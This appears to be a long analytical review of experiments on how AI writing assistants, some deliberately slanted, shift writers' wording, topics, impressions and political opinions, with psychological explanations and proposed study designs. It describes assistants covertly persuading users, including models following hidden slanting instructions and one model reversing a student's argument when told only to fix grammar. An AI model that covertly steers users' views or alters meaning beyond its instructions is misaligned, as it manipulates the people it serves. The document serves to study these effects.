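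Even a separate analysis of people who refused every suggestion could mislead, because they may have been different from the start. The researchers randomly assigned people to have an assistant, but participants chose whether to accept its suggestions. Suppose the assistant has no effect, so support for testing averages 3.0 with or without it, and keen supporters of testing ignore the suggestions because they have plenty to say. If the 70% who accept something average 2.8, the 30% who accept nothing must average about 3.47, since 0.7 × 2.8 + 0.3 × 3.47 ≈ 3.0. The refusers would then average nearly half a point more than the unassisted group, which would wrongly look like a shift toward the assistant's position.

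The error could equally be in the opposite direction. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If opponents of testing did the same, those who accepted no suggestions started out further from the assistant's position than the average person, and comparing them with the unassisted group would understate how far they moved. The second experiment could settle part of this, because each person's answer from weeks earlier shows where they started. A more direct test would randomly assign some people to receive suggestions they can read but cannot accept.

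The result is also hard to reconcile with the one about the list. People who read a list of arguments and people who read suggestions without accepting them both saw the assistant's arguments and copied none of them. If the second group's opinions shifted about as much as those of everyone else with an assistant, while the list had a smaller effect, then the timing of the arguments, or their fit with the writer's last sentence, must have added to the effect.

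### A test by another team

*Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), a University of Chicago study, used a slanted assistant for a different purpose, and its results are more mixed. The researchers asked 672 people to compare two applicants for a financial analyst job, "Jennifer" and "John", whose résumés listed the same grades, degree and test scores. Participants wrote about 150 words on each applicant with an assistant based on GPT-4o, which suggested short phrases when they pressed Tab. They had to request suggestions at least eight times but never had to accept one.

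A third of the participants received suggestions about Jennifer that stressed competence, with words such as "confident" and "decisive". Another third received suggestions that stressed her warmth, with words such as "friendly". The rest received neutral suggestions about her, and everyone received neutral suggestions about John. This design improves on the earlier ones because the comparison group also wrote with an assistant, so any difference between the groups comes from the wording of the suggestions.

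The wording of the suggestions carried over into what participants wrote. Competence suggestions raised the share of competence words in the evaluations of Jennifer by 3 percentage points, or about five words in a typical evaluation of 166 words. Warmth suggestions did the same for warmth words. Participants accepted about three-quarters of the suggestions they saw, and about 40% of their final text came from the assistant.

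Impressions of Jennifer changed less consistently. Participants rated the two applicants against each other on seven-point scales. Compared with neutral suggestions, competence suggestions lowered Jennifer's rating for warmth by 0.39 points and for friendliness by 0.30, but did not reliably make her seem more competent. Her rating for technical skill rose by 0.22 points, which could be chance, and her ratings for leadership, experience and confidence changed less. More people chose her as a trusted leader after competence suggestions than after warmth suggestions (98 against 75), but not reliably more than after neutral suggestions.

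Even these changes are weaker evidence of a changed mind than they appear, because the participants' own evaluations stayed on the screen as notes while they rated Jennifer. Someone who had accepted the word "friendly" could read it there and rate her accordingly. This tests whether people rely on a text that an assistant helped to write, which is a realistic question about hiring, but it doesn't show that they would think the same of Jennifer without the text in view.

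The suggestions did not clearly change whom people chose to hire. Of the people given competence suggestions, 45% chose Jennifer, compared with 41% of those given neutral suggestions and 40% of those given warmth suggestions. Differences this small often arise by chance. But with about 220 people in each group, the gap between competence and neutral suggestions is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, so competence suggestions could still have raised Jennifer's share by ten points.

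Liu and colleagues put more weight on the salary results. With neutral suggestions, people offered Jennifer an average of $984 less than John, a statistically significant gap. With competence suggestions, the gap was $356 and no longer significant, and the researchers conclude that these suggestions eliminated it. That doesn't follow, because a gap can lose its significance without having reliably shrunk. The two gaps differ by $628, but the reported test results imply a standard error of about $450 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap was also smaller with warmth suggestions ($671) than with neutral ones, although warmth suggestions should have widened it if the stereotype was holding Jennifer's salary down.

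The researchers also checked whether people who saw or accepted more suggestions made different decisions, and found no consistent pattern. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because people chose how many suggestions to accept, and those who accepted many may have differed in other ways.

The experiment therefore supports part of the earlier findings on latent persuasion. A different team, using a newer model and shorter suggestions, again found that writers adopt the assistant's slant in their text. The evidence that the slant then affects their judgement is patchy. But this result can neither confirm nor refute the earlier findings on political views, because an impression of an invented job applicant is a different kind of attitude from a view on the death penalty.

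### Strong slants and short delays

The experiments used much stronger slants than most products are likely to have. The assistant that Jakesch and colleagues built supported the intended side in 86% of its full sentences and the other side in at most 6%, a difference of at least 80 percentage points. If a commercial assistant leaned 55 to 45, a difference of 10 points, and the effect on attitudes were proportional to the slant, the effect size would fall from about 0.2 to about 0.025. Detecting an effect that small with 80% probability would take about 25,000 people in each group.

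Nobody knows whether the effect is proportional to the slant. A weak slant might have more influence than the calculation implies, because mixed suggestions arouse less suspicion than suggestions that all favour one side. It might have less if each favourable argument is largely cancelled by an unfavourable one soon afterwards. An experiment could test this by giving different groups assistants whose suggestions favour one side 55%, 70% or 85% of the time, but it would have to be much larger than any of these experiments.

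Earlier research suggests that a slant in tone, without any argument, can carry over into what people write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender stereotypes in predictive text, describes work by Kenneth Arnold and colleagues in which people wrote more positive reviews when the suggestions were skewed positive, and more negative ones when they were skewed negative. It also cites evidence that longer suggestions have more influence on the opinions people express. If so, the long suggestions in the political experiments would have had more effect than the few words a phone keyboard offers.

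Timing probably also helped the experiments find an effect. Participants wrote and answered the survey in the same session, when the arguments were still fresh. To explain why the study had done its participants little harm, Jakesch and colleagues wrote that the shift was "likely transient" and no greater than those people ordinarily encounter in advertising. Elsewhere in the paper, they warned of large-scale influence. Both could be true if people use a slanted assistant every day, since daily use could renew a small effect that fades overnight. None of the slanted-assistant experiments followed people for long enough to find out, though the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tracked opinions over a longer period.

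Ordinary writers also differ from the participants. In 2023, six in ten participants leaned liberal and 57% had a university degree. More importantly, they wrote about a subject that somebody else had chosen. People who choose to post about fracking usually have something to say about it and may have less use for a suggestion. But an employee who must write about an unfamiliar policy on a tight deadline is in much the same position as the participants.

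These experiments used models that are now old: a version of GPT-3 in the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the two that followed, and GPT-4o, from 2024, in the Chicago study. A current model would follow hidden instructions more reliably than GPT-3 did and could fit its arguments more closely to what the writer had already said, so the same experiment might well find a larger effect today. But writers have had years to get used to grey text at the cursor and may pay it less attention than people did when it was new.

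## Why writing with suggestions might change a writer's mind

People's opinions changed in the slanted-assistant experiments, but the experiments did not explain why. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had not designed its experiments to find the cause, and named three possible explanations from older psychology: self-perception, cognitive dissonance and biased scanning. Jakesch and colleagues also considered two simpler explanations, that the suggestions gave people new arguments or that people deferred to a source that seemed to know more than they did.

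### Five explanations

Suppose someone who thinks social media does more harm than good accepts a suggested sentence about families who keep in touch across continents. A few minutes later, in a survey, they rate social media slightly higher than they otherwise would have.

Writers may change their minds because they learn something from the suggestions. For example, a suggestion might contain a good point about migrant families, whom the writer had never thought about. If new information explains the effect, suggestions should influence people most on subjects they know little about, and reading a suggestion should change their minds about as much as accepting it.

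Writers might also change their minds because they defer to the assistant. In the 2023 experiment, 84% of people who shared the assistant's opinion called the assistant knowledgeable. If people defer to it, a verdict such as "social media is good for society" should influence them even without a reason, and describing the same software as a simple typing aid should weaken the effect. Jakesch and colleagues had presented the assistant as a support tool, though, and participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

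In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often infer their own attitudes from what they have done, as an outside observer would, a process he called self-perception. A person with no settled view who has just written three positive sentences about social media may conclude that they like it. The effect should be strongest in people with weak views, and it depends on them seeing the sentences as a free expression of what they think.

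Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people dislike having conflicting thoughts, such as "I doubt this" and "I have just written it". Because they can't undo the writing, they can ease the conflict by doubting the claim less. Dissonance should therefore affect only people who wrote something they disagreed with. Later researchers added that it requires free choice, because people who wrote under orders can explain what they wrote by pointing to the orders.

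The idea of biased scanning comes from research by Irving Janis and Bert King in the 1950s. A person who argues for one side searches their memory for points in its favour, and those points come to mind first when somebody then asks for their opinion. They may already have known that social media helps distant families, but now they think of it first. The light-bulb experiments on defaults rested on a similar idea. If this explanation is right, the shift in opinion should fade as other considerations come back to mind, and it should be smaller if people think about the opposing arguments before they answer.

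### Older experiments on essays and attitudes

In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the task more favourably, supposedly because $20 was a good enough reason to lie and $1 was not. Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. In this procedure, known as induced compliance, they asked students to write an essay in favour of something they opposed, and either stressed that the students could refuse or just told them to begin. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) cites two meta-analyses of such work, with average effect sizes of 0.51 and 0.81.

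Most of these experiments were very small. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) list about a hundred in *When Replication Fails*, and the large majority had fewer than 25 people per group. None was preregistered. One from 1983 had ten students in each group and an effect size of 2.40. With groups of ten, only an effect size of about 0.94 or more is statistically significant.

In a field experiment, Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues (2020), in *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing*, compared giving people arguments for following a rule with asking them to come up with their own. Both methods increased compliance, but only people who came up with their own arguments rated the rule as more important than a control group did. According to *Train to sustain*, which summarises earlier research for a health training programme, one or two self-generated arguments can persuade better than ten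 supplied ones, even when the supplied ones are of higher quality. The advantage shrinks when people have to produce many.

*Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, offers three reasons why people may be persuaded by arguments they come up with themselves. They scrutinise their own ideas less than other people's, they don't feel pushed, and they choose the reasons they find most convincing. An accepted suggestion is only partly the writer's own, because the software wrote the sentence and the writer chose it. How much these reasons apply to writing assistants depends on whether writers come to treat the sentence as their own.

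### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues repeated the essay experiment in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and, after exclusions, compared the opinions of 3,822. At almost every university, the students read that a committee was considering a large rise in tuition fees. The experimenter told one group to write arguments for the rise. A second group had the same task, but the experimenter reminded them that taking part was voluntary, and they signed a form saying they understood this. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the committee to study. Everyone wrote for three to five minutes and then rated the fee rise from 1 to 9.

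Reminding students that they were free to decline made no detectable difference to how they rated the fee rise. Students who had the reminder gave the rise an average of 2.60, compared with 2.66 for those who only had instructions (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Those who had the reminder did feel freer to decline, rating their freedom at 6.5 on another nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the others.

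Writing the essay made students less hostile to the fee rise, though they were still firmly against it. The third group, which had not argued for the rise, gave it an average rating of 2.14, and the free-choice group's average was 0.26 standard deviations higher. Most students had also given their opinion about two weeks earlier. Since then, those who argued for the rise had moved up by about one point, but the third group had also moved up by half a point. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have made the essay's effect look twice as large as it was.

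The students' feelings fit dissonance theory only in part. Those who argued for the rise reported feeling more conflicted than the third group did, as the theory predicts. But discomfort should also cause the attitude change, and the students who felt most conflicted tended to end up less favourable to the rise. However, the questions about feelings came after the attitude question, so students who had already resolved the conflict by changing their minds may have remembered less of it.

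Defenders of dissonance theory objected that the instructed students still felt moderately free, so they might have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers and colleagues reply that the supposedly unfree group felt even freer in nine earlier experiments where researchers still reported an effect. A reanalysis by other critics found that, among the students who argued for the rise, those who felt freer had more favourable attitudes towards it. Sleegers and colleagues point out that strong opponents of the rise may have both felt less free and been harder to persuade. They claim to have raised serious doubts about the most popular way of testing dissonance theory, but not to have disproved the theory.

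Vaidis and colleagues argue that the discomfort also counts against self-perception, which doesn't involve discomfort. That seems too strong, since someone can feel uneasy about an essay and still draw conclusions from having written it. It is a bigger problem for self-perception that choice had no effect, because people have little reason to infer their opinions from an essay they had to write. Biased scanning requires neither free choice nor discomfort. The students also had to think of the arguments themselves, so their shift can't have come from arguments someone gave them or from respect for an expert.

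### What happens at the cursor

Unlike those students, someone using a writing assistant isn't told which side to take. For *Reactive Writers*, researchers had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant and interviewed them immediately afterwards. They replayed each session, paused it when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking at that moment. From the answers, they built a sequence of three stages.

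The first possible explanation is called attention capture. When a writer stops to think, a finished sentence appears within a second or two. One writer said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Another began typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

Session logs from the 2023 experiment fit these accounts. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. They appeared only when the writer paused, so the researchers looked at when people writing without an assistant paused and calculated that suggestions would have been visible to them for 72 seconds. The assisted writers therefore probably spent around 40 seconds evaluating suggestions, and perhaps more, since they may also have read them during pauses they would otherwise have used for planning.

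Writers decided whether to include a suggestion mainly by asking themselves whether they agreed with it. Many accepted a sentence as long as it didn't contradict their views. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Two others said that after a few sentences they had begun pressing the tab key without reading to the end. Most writers felt in full control because they could delete anything they didn't like. But they could judge only the suggestions they saw, and the assistant's slant determined which ideas those contained.

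In the last stage, which the researchers call post-hoc personalization, writers adapted the text they had accepted. Some shortened it or swapped in words they used more often. One writer wasn't sure that the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, so they deleted "overall" from a sentence saying that it is good for society and kept the rest. The same person accepted a general sentence about connecting people around the world, then explained from their own experience why they agreed with it. The reasons in the essay were then the writer's own, even though the subject came from the assistant's suggestion.

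Writing with suggestions looks much like self-persuasion. *Re-Examining the Agentic Shift*, an experiment on how people's sense of control affects persuasion, found that self-persuasion worked better on people who felt in control, and direct persuasion by an authority worked better on people who did not. If that applies here, the writers' confidence that they were in control may have made them easier to influence.

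Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and people are often wrong about why they did something. The replays probably helped the writers remember which sentence they had accepted, but couldn't show what they would have written without the suggestion.

### From suggested topics to written ones

The researchers then used a larger sample, the logs of 1,291 sessions, to compare each of the 20 topics' share of the suggestions with its share of the final essays. If one topic's share of the suggestions was 10 percentage points higher than another's, its share of the essays was 6.4 points higher on average. Differences in the topics' shares of the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in their shares of the essays. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in that group's essays.

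Part of this link is inevitable because the essays contain sentences that people accepted from the assistant. So the researchers repeated the analysis with only the words people had typed themselves. The link was weaker but still clear. A 10-point difference in the suggestions corresponded to a 2.4-point difference in self-written text, and suggestions accounted for 51% of the variation.

The researchers also looked at individual writers. Each suggestion a person saw on a topic was associated with 4.4 more words about it in their essay, or about two more when counting only words the person had typed. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the essay mentioned it by 3.97, and the odds that the person wrote about it in their own words by 1.65. If someone otherwise had a 20% chance of mentioning loneliness, the first ratio would raise it to about 50% and the second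 to about 29%.

These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because the software bases each suggestion on what the writer has just typed. A person who starts a sentence about loneliness gets suggestions about loneliness. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal, but random assignment does show that the assistants changed the topics of the essays as a whole. Comparing only the text that the assisted and unassisted groups wrote themselves would show how far the influence went beyond copying.

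The researchers compare this with agenda-setting, the theory that news organisations have more power over which issues people think about than over what they think. The two are harder to separate when the question is whether social media is good for society, because people have to weigh several considerations to answer it. Someone who has spent four minutes writing about addiction and bullying is likely to give those more weight, which is the process that biased scanning describes.

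### Arguing back

Some interviewees did resist. One disagreed with a suggestion and argued the opposite position on the same subject, explaining that "it made me want to push back at it". In such cases, the assistant still influences the topic, but the writer thinks of reasons against its position. If biased scanning is right, these writers should move away from the assistant's view.

There is some evidence that people are less inclined to argue with an AI than with another person, though it comes from studies of conversation, not writing assistance. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a language model that always argued against their first position. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded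 than those who believed they were talking to a person. In earlier pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones, so arguing with it seemed pointless.

Tomaino concludes that people were more persuaded because they argued less. But the experiments varied only whom people thought they were talking to, so people may instead have argued less because they were already partly persuaded. It is also unclear how the finding would apply to inline suggestions. Writers don't expect to persuade an autocomplete tool, so they may let a weak argument pass that they would have challenged in a conversation, though they may still answer it for their readers' benefit.

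### Which explanations fit

Dissonance fits the evidence least well as a general explanation, because it requires people to write things they doubt, and the interviewees mostly accepted sentences they at least loosely agreed with. It may still affect the occasional hurried writer who sends a sentence they don't believe.

Self-perception is a somewhat better explanation. Jakesch and colleagues see a sign of it in the assistant's strong influence on people who often accepted its suggestions. But people who already shared the assistant's view accepted more suggestions, so the pattern is hard to interpret. The reported shift among people who accepted no suggestions, if it holds up, is hard to explain by self-perception, because their essays contained none of the assistant's words from which to infer their own views. They could still have inferred their views from what they typed themselves, if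 the suggestions had influenced that too.

The University of Chicago hiring experiment comes closer to a test, since participants could reread their own evaluations while they rated the applicants. *Who gets hired, paid and liked* attributes its salary result to the words evaluators chose as they wrote, not to persuasion. The paper also reports that suggestions stressing Jennifer's competence made her seem more competent, as self-perception would predict. This is only weak support, because the increase over neutral suggestions was not reliable and biased scanning also predicts it.

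New arguments and deference probably both contribute, but suggestions had a stronger effect than a list, which suggests that something else contributes too. Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that new information explains the change. Unassisted writers typically began with two positive points about social media and ended critically. Assisted writers followed the same general pattern, but their essays leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence, and the gap between assisted and unassisted essays did not grow. If good arguments had been winning people over, the researchers reason, the gap should have widened as the arguments accumulated. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the essays include suggested sentences that the writers accepted. The gap could have stayed steady because people accepted suggestions at a steady rate, even if their private opinions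 were changing gradually.

Biased scanning fits the most findings. It can account for the change in topics, an effect on people who read suggestions without accepting them, and the students who became less hostile to higher fees whether or not they felt free to refuse. It might also explain why the list had less influence, since a suggestion arrives just when the writer is looking for something to say. But nobody has tested it directly by measuring which considerations came to mind when participants answered the survey, which is partly why it hasn't been ruled out.

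### An experiment to separate them

A study could test the five explanations by asking people for their opinions and, two weeks later, having them write with different versions of a slanted assistant. One group would accept its arguments as usual. A second would see the same arguments at the cursor but not accept them. A third would accept suggestions that stated a verdict without giving reasons. A comparison group would write with an assistant that had no slant. All five explanations predict a shift in the first group, but their predictions for the other groups differ.

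| Explanation | Arguments people can only read | Verdicts without reasons | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Shift | Little or none | Larger when the arguments are unfamiliar |
| Deference | Shift | Shift | Larger when the assistant has an "expert" label |
| Self-perception | Little or none | Shift | Largest among undecided people |
| Dissonance | Little or none | Shift | Only among people who began on the other side |
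| Biased scanning | Shift | Little or none | Shrinks once people think of opposing arguments |

To check the last of these signs, the researchers could ask half of each group, including the comparison group, to list arguments against the assistant's position just before the survey. This should narrow the gap between the groups if the assistant had only brought one side to mind, but most of the gap should remain if people had learned something new from the assistant.

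More than one explanation could be true, so the experiment would have to measure the size of each shift, not just whether it occurs. Suppose the usual assistant moves opinions by 0.2 standard deviations and the read-only version by 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 6,300 in all. That is about four times as many as took part in the 2023 experiment, and comparing people by their earlier opinion or by whether they listed opposing arguments would require even more.

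## Experiments with ordinary writing assistants

Researchers would ideally measure the effect of a slant by comparing a slanted assistant with a neutral one, but a neutral assistant is hard to build. *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018) describes a phone keyboard that suggested phrases for restaurant reviews. Because most online reviews are favourable, the researchers trained the software on equal numbers of reviews at each star rating from one to five, but its suggestions still leaned positive.

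The researchers found this by taking real reviews, stopping each one partway through, and comparing the phrase the software would have suggested with the words the reviewer wrote next. Judges then chose the more positive of the two. At the start of a sentence, they chose the suggestion in 164 of 263 cases, or 62%. The positive bias was weaker mid-sentence, and single-word suggestions showed no clear bias. One possible reason for the bias is that even angry reviews contain friendly phrases, such as "a friend recommended this to me".

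### Reviews and self-introductions

Arnold and colleagues tested whether such a lean changes what people write by having 38 people each review four restaurants on their phones. For two reviews, the software suggested the more positive of the phrases that fit the sentence, and for the other two it suggested the more negative ones. The researchers deliberately skewed both versions, but the positive version's suggestions were not measurably more positive than those of their ordinary keyboard. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing an ordinary assistant with a less positive one.

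Judges scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive suggestions and 0.98 with the negative ones. That gap is about three-quarters of the gap between reviews whose writers' own ratings were one star apart. The amount of criticism did not reliably change, perhaps because even the negative version suggested more praise than criticism on average.

Later work by the same team, *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, found that people wrote shorter image captions when they had suggestions, and used fewer words that the software had not predicted. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), people wrote film reviews with suggestions slanted for or against the film. Those whose opinion matched the slant mostly did not notice it until the researchers pointed it out. One participant writing a critical review did notice, and complained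 that "it was coming out positively".

Suggestions can also change what people say about themselves. Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a hospitality website. The researchers trained three versions of GPT-2, an early language model, each to favour a topic (hobbies, work or hospitality) rather than an opinion. People whose assistant favoured hobbies wrote about 20 words on hobbies and interests, compared with 10 and 7 in the other two groups. People whose assistant favoured work wrote about 14 words on work and education, compared with 6 in each of the other groups. The hospitality version made less difference, probably because most people writing to guests mention hosting anyway.

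The differences in hobbies and work remained after Poddar and colleagues adjusted for how many words each person had accepted, which suggests that reading the suggestions influenced what people wrote, apart from the words they accepted. That evidence is weaker because people chose how much to accept. The two people who sorted the text by topic also knew which assistant each writer had used, which could have exaggerated all of these differences.

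### Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested an assistant that nobody had deliberately slanted. The researchers told GPT-4o the writer's subject and asked it for completions of up to ten words. Sixty Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Roughly half of them received the assistant's suggestions.

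The model tended to make Western suggestions without being told to. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. When the researchers added "Give American suggestions" to the instructions, the model's behavior changed little. It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer's text made the context clear.

Agarwal and colleagues used software that converts each essay into a long list of numbers representing its content and style. They then scored how closely the lists for two essays matched, with 1 as the closest possible match. The average score between Indian and American essays on the same subject rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). This result is less certain than it looks because the statistical test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays from 118 people as independent, a problem it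 shares with the analysis of sentences in the 2023 experiment.

A second method supports this. The researchers trained software to guess a writer's country from an essay, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 84% when the writers had suggestions. For the emails alone, it fell from 83% to 60%, not far above guessing. People rarely mention food or films like biryani or Bollywood in an email about leave, so the suggestions must have changed something about how they wrote. Correcting the Indian writers' grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because errors fell by a similar amount in both countries.

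It is less clear whether Indians came to write like Americans, as the title implies. With the assistant, Indian essays became more similar to unassisted American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, while American essays became more similar to unassisted Indian ones by 0.12. That is a small difference for a sample of this size. Both groups may have moved toward the model's style, which was already somewhat closer to American writing. The assistant's text also made up more of the Indian participants' essays, 53% on average compared with 42% for the Americans.

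Two Indian participants' essays about Diwali illustrate the loss. One, written without suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, letting off firecrackers and lighting earthen lamps. The other, written with suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks but filled out the essay with family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth". The choice of topic changed less. Three Indian essays written with suggestions named sushi as a favourite food and none written without them did, but the share choosing Christmas hardly differed (14% and 12.5%).

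### How AI changes the impression a writer makes

In the largest of these studies, Röttger and colleagues measured what readers thought of the writer. In the summer of 2025, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals, drawn from a list of 100 balanced between left and right, and wrote a paragraph about each. Then Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another paragraph based on the person's numerical rating, bullet points or own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

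Writers preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience can hardly explain this, because they had already written their own paragraph. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. They edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and a typical edit changed about 4% of the text.

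Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. Each person rated ten paragraphs on 29 points. The main analysis compared each writer's own paragraph with the edited AI version and left out the cases where the writer had preferred their own, since those writers would presumably not have sent the AI's text. Including those cases made little difference.

When writers used AI, they seemed more extreme in their political opinions, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points (about a third of a standard deviation). The largest shift was in how informative their paragraphs seemed (23.4 points). They also came across as friendlier, more optimistic and less angry. Their apparent openness to changing their minds fell by less than a point.

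Readers also guessed that the writers had more education and higher incomes. The odds of placing a writer in a higher category were 5.3 times as large for education and 4.4 times as large for income. Multiplying the odds by 5.3 would raise a 30% chance of seeming university-educated to about 69%. The odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as large, while the effect on perceived race was slight.

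The writers also answered the same questions about themselves, and readers' judgements matched those answers less well when AI had helped. Without this comparison, a change in readers' impressions could have meant that they were judging more accurately, since a nervous writer may be an expert and better prose could help readers see that.

The effects were similar for all three models and depended more on the input the model was given. Across the 20 judgements that used a 100-point scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model was given only a number and 10.2 when it was given bullet points. When it had the writer's full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 if the instruction was to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was to "rewrite" it. So people who write their own draft first roughly halve the distortion but don't eliminate it.

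AI also made writers seem more alike in confidence. People whose own paragraphs had seemed unusually hesitant gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed very confident gained 2.6. Some of that contrast could be due to chance, because only about ten people rated each paragraph. The lowest-scoring paragraphs probably included some that had drawn harsh raters, and a second paragraph by the same writer would tend to score higher even without AI. The drop in the standard deviation of perceived confidence, from 24.1 for the writers' own paragraphs to 20.5 for the AI-assisted ones, is firmer evidence.

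Writers welcomed some of these changes in principle. On average, they rated the acceptability of AI making their writing seem clearer at 81 out of 100, more informative at 72, and more politically extreme at 35. They also disliked the idea of AI changing the emotions or background that readers would infer. Yet they mostly accepted text that made these unwanted changes. Follow-up studies found that warning writers made no reliable difference and that reducing the text's apparent extremity made it less popular.

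Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that participants had less reason to be careful than someone writing to an employer or a newspaper. Participants also had not chosen their topics, but the results were much the same when the researchers excluded proposals that writers knew little or cared little about.

### Trust and persuasion

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. They gave 802 new readers 20 pence for each of four paragraphs and let them send any part of it to the paragraph's author. They told readers that the author would receive three times what they sent and could return some of it, so sending more was a sign of trust. Readers sent 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI.

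Another 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further toward the writer's side than the unassisted ones did. A difference that small, measured immediately after reading, would probably not change many votes, but it is in addition to the effect of an unassisted paragraph arguing for the same side.

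Both experiments used 200 pairs of paragraphs in which AI had changed readers' impressions the most and 200 in which it had changed them the least. Where impressions had changed the most, AI raised the amount readers sent by 2.49 pence and the shift in opinion by 2.87 points. Where they had changed the least, it raised the amount by 0.58 pence and had no detectable effect on persuasion. Röttger and colleagues infer that the added trust and persuasion come specifically from AI that distorts readers' impressions.

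Another possible explanation is that the human paragraphs in the first set were easier to beat. AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so that set probably contains many weak ones. The model also worked only from bullet points in all of these pairs, and it may have added facts or reasons that persuaded people on their merits. One way to check would be to compare the AI paragraphs in the two sets. If they were equally persuasive, the difference would come from the human writing.

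### Essays that took no side

Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 American participants write essays on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o mini. Of those 55, 12 refused to let the model write any of their essay, 16 used it lightly, for information or advice, and 27 had it generate much or all of the text.

GPT-4o then sorted the essays by whether they argued yes, argued no or stayed neutral. The neutral share was 69% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among the people who wrote alone. For example, if 40% of the unassisted essays were neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be.

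But people chose to be heavy users, and someone with no firm view on money and happiness may be more inclined to let the assistant write the essay. The only randomized comparison is between the 55 people with the chat window and the 45 without it. If 40% of the light users' essays were neutral, as in the group without the window, the neutral share for the whole assisted group would be about 54%. With groups this small, a 14-point gap could easily be chance.

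Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did. But they were about as satisfied with their essays and reported struggling just as much to write them.

### Editing someone else's argument

Abdulhai and colleagues studied editing separately from ghostwriting, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. They gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

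They measured change much as Agarwal and colleagues had, by turning each essay into a list of numbers and measuring how far revision moved it. The students' revisions moved their essays a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. The models also replaced much more of the vocabulary. When asked for a general revision, they cut pronouns by 40–60%, so that much of the first-person experience disappeared.

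The most striking claim is that the models changed the meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. In one example, a student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. In Claude's version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reasoning. Claude also dropped "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently enough to enjoy their advantages.

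It is less clear how often this happens. In the main analysis, the models received the expert's comments along with the instruction about grammar. Those comments often asked for better evidence or clearer claims, so a model that acted on them disobeyed the grammar instruction to follow the comments. Without the comments, the change was much smaller. On one of the study's two scales, it fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini.

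The researchers' "minimal" instruction was also less restrictive than it sounds, because it told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar word count. On the other scale, Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.24 to 0.35 under this instruction, compared with about 0.04 and 0.05 under the grammar instruction. A writer who asks an assistant only to fix the grammar therefore runs a much smaller risk than one who asks for a rewrite.

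These numbers can't show how much of the change was in the argument, because they also depend on style and will change when an essay says the same thing in more formal words. The reversed sentence about self-driving cars is clear evidence of a changed claim, but it is a single example. To find out how common such changes are, people would have to read each pair of essays and mark every claim that the model had added, dropped or reversed. All three models were also small and cheap, and stronger current models may follow a narrow instruction more closely.

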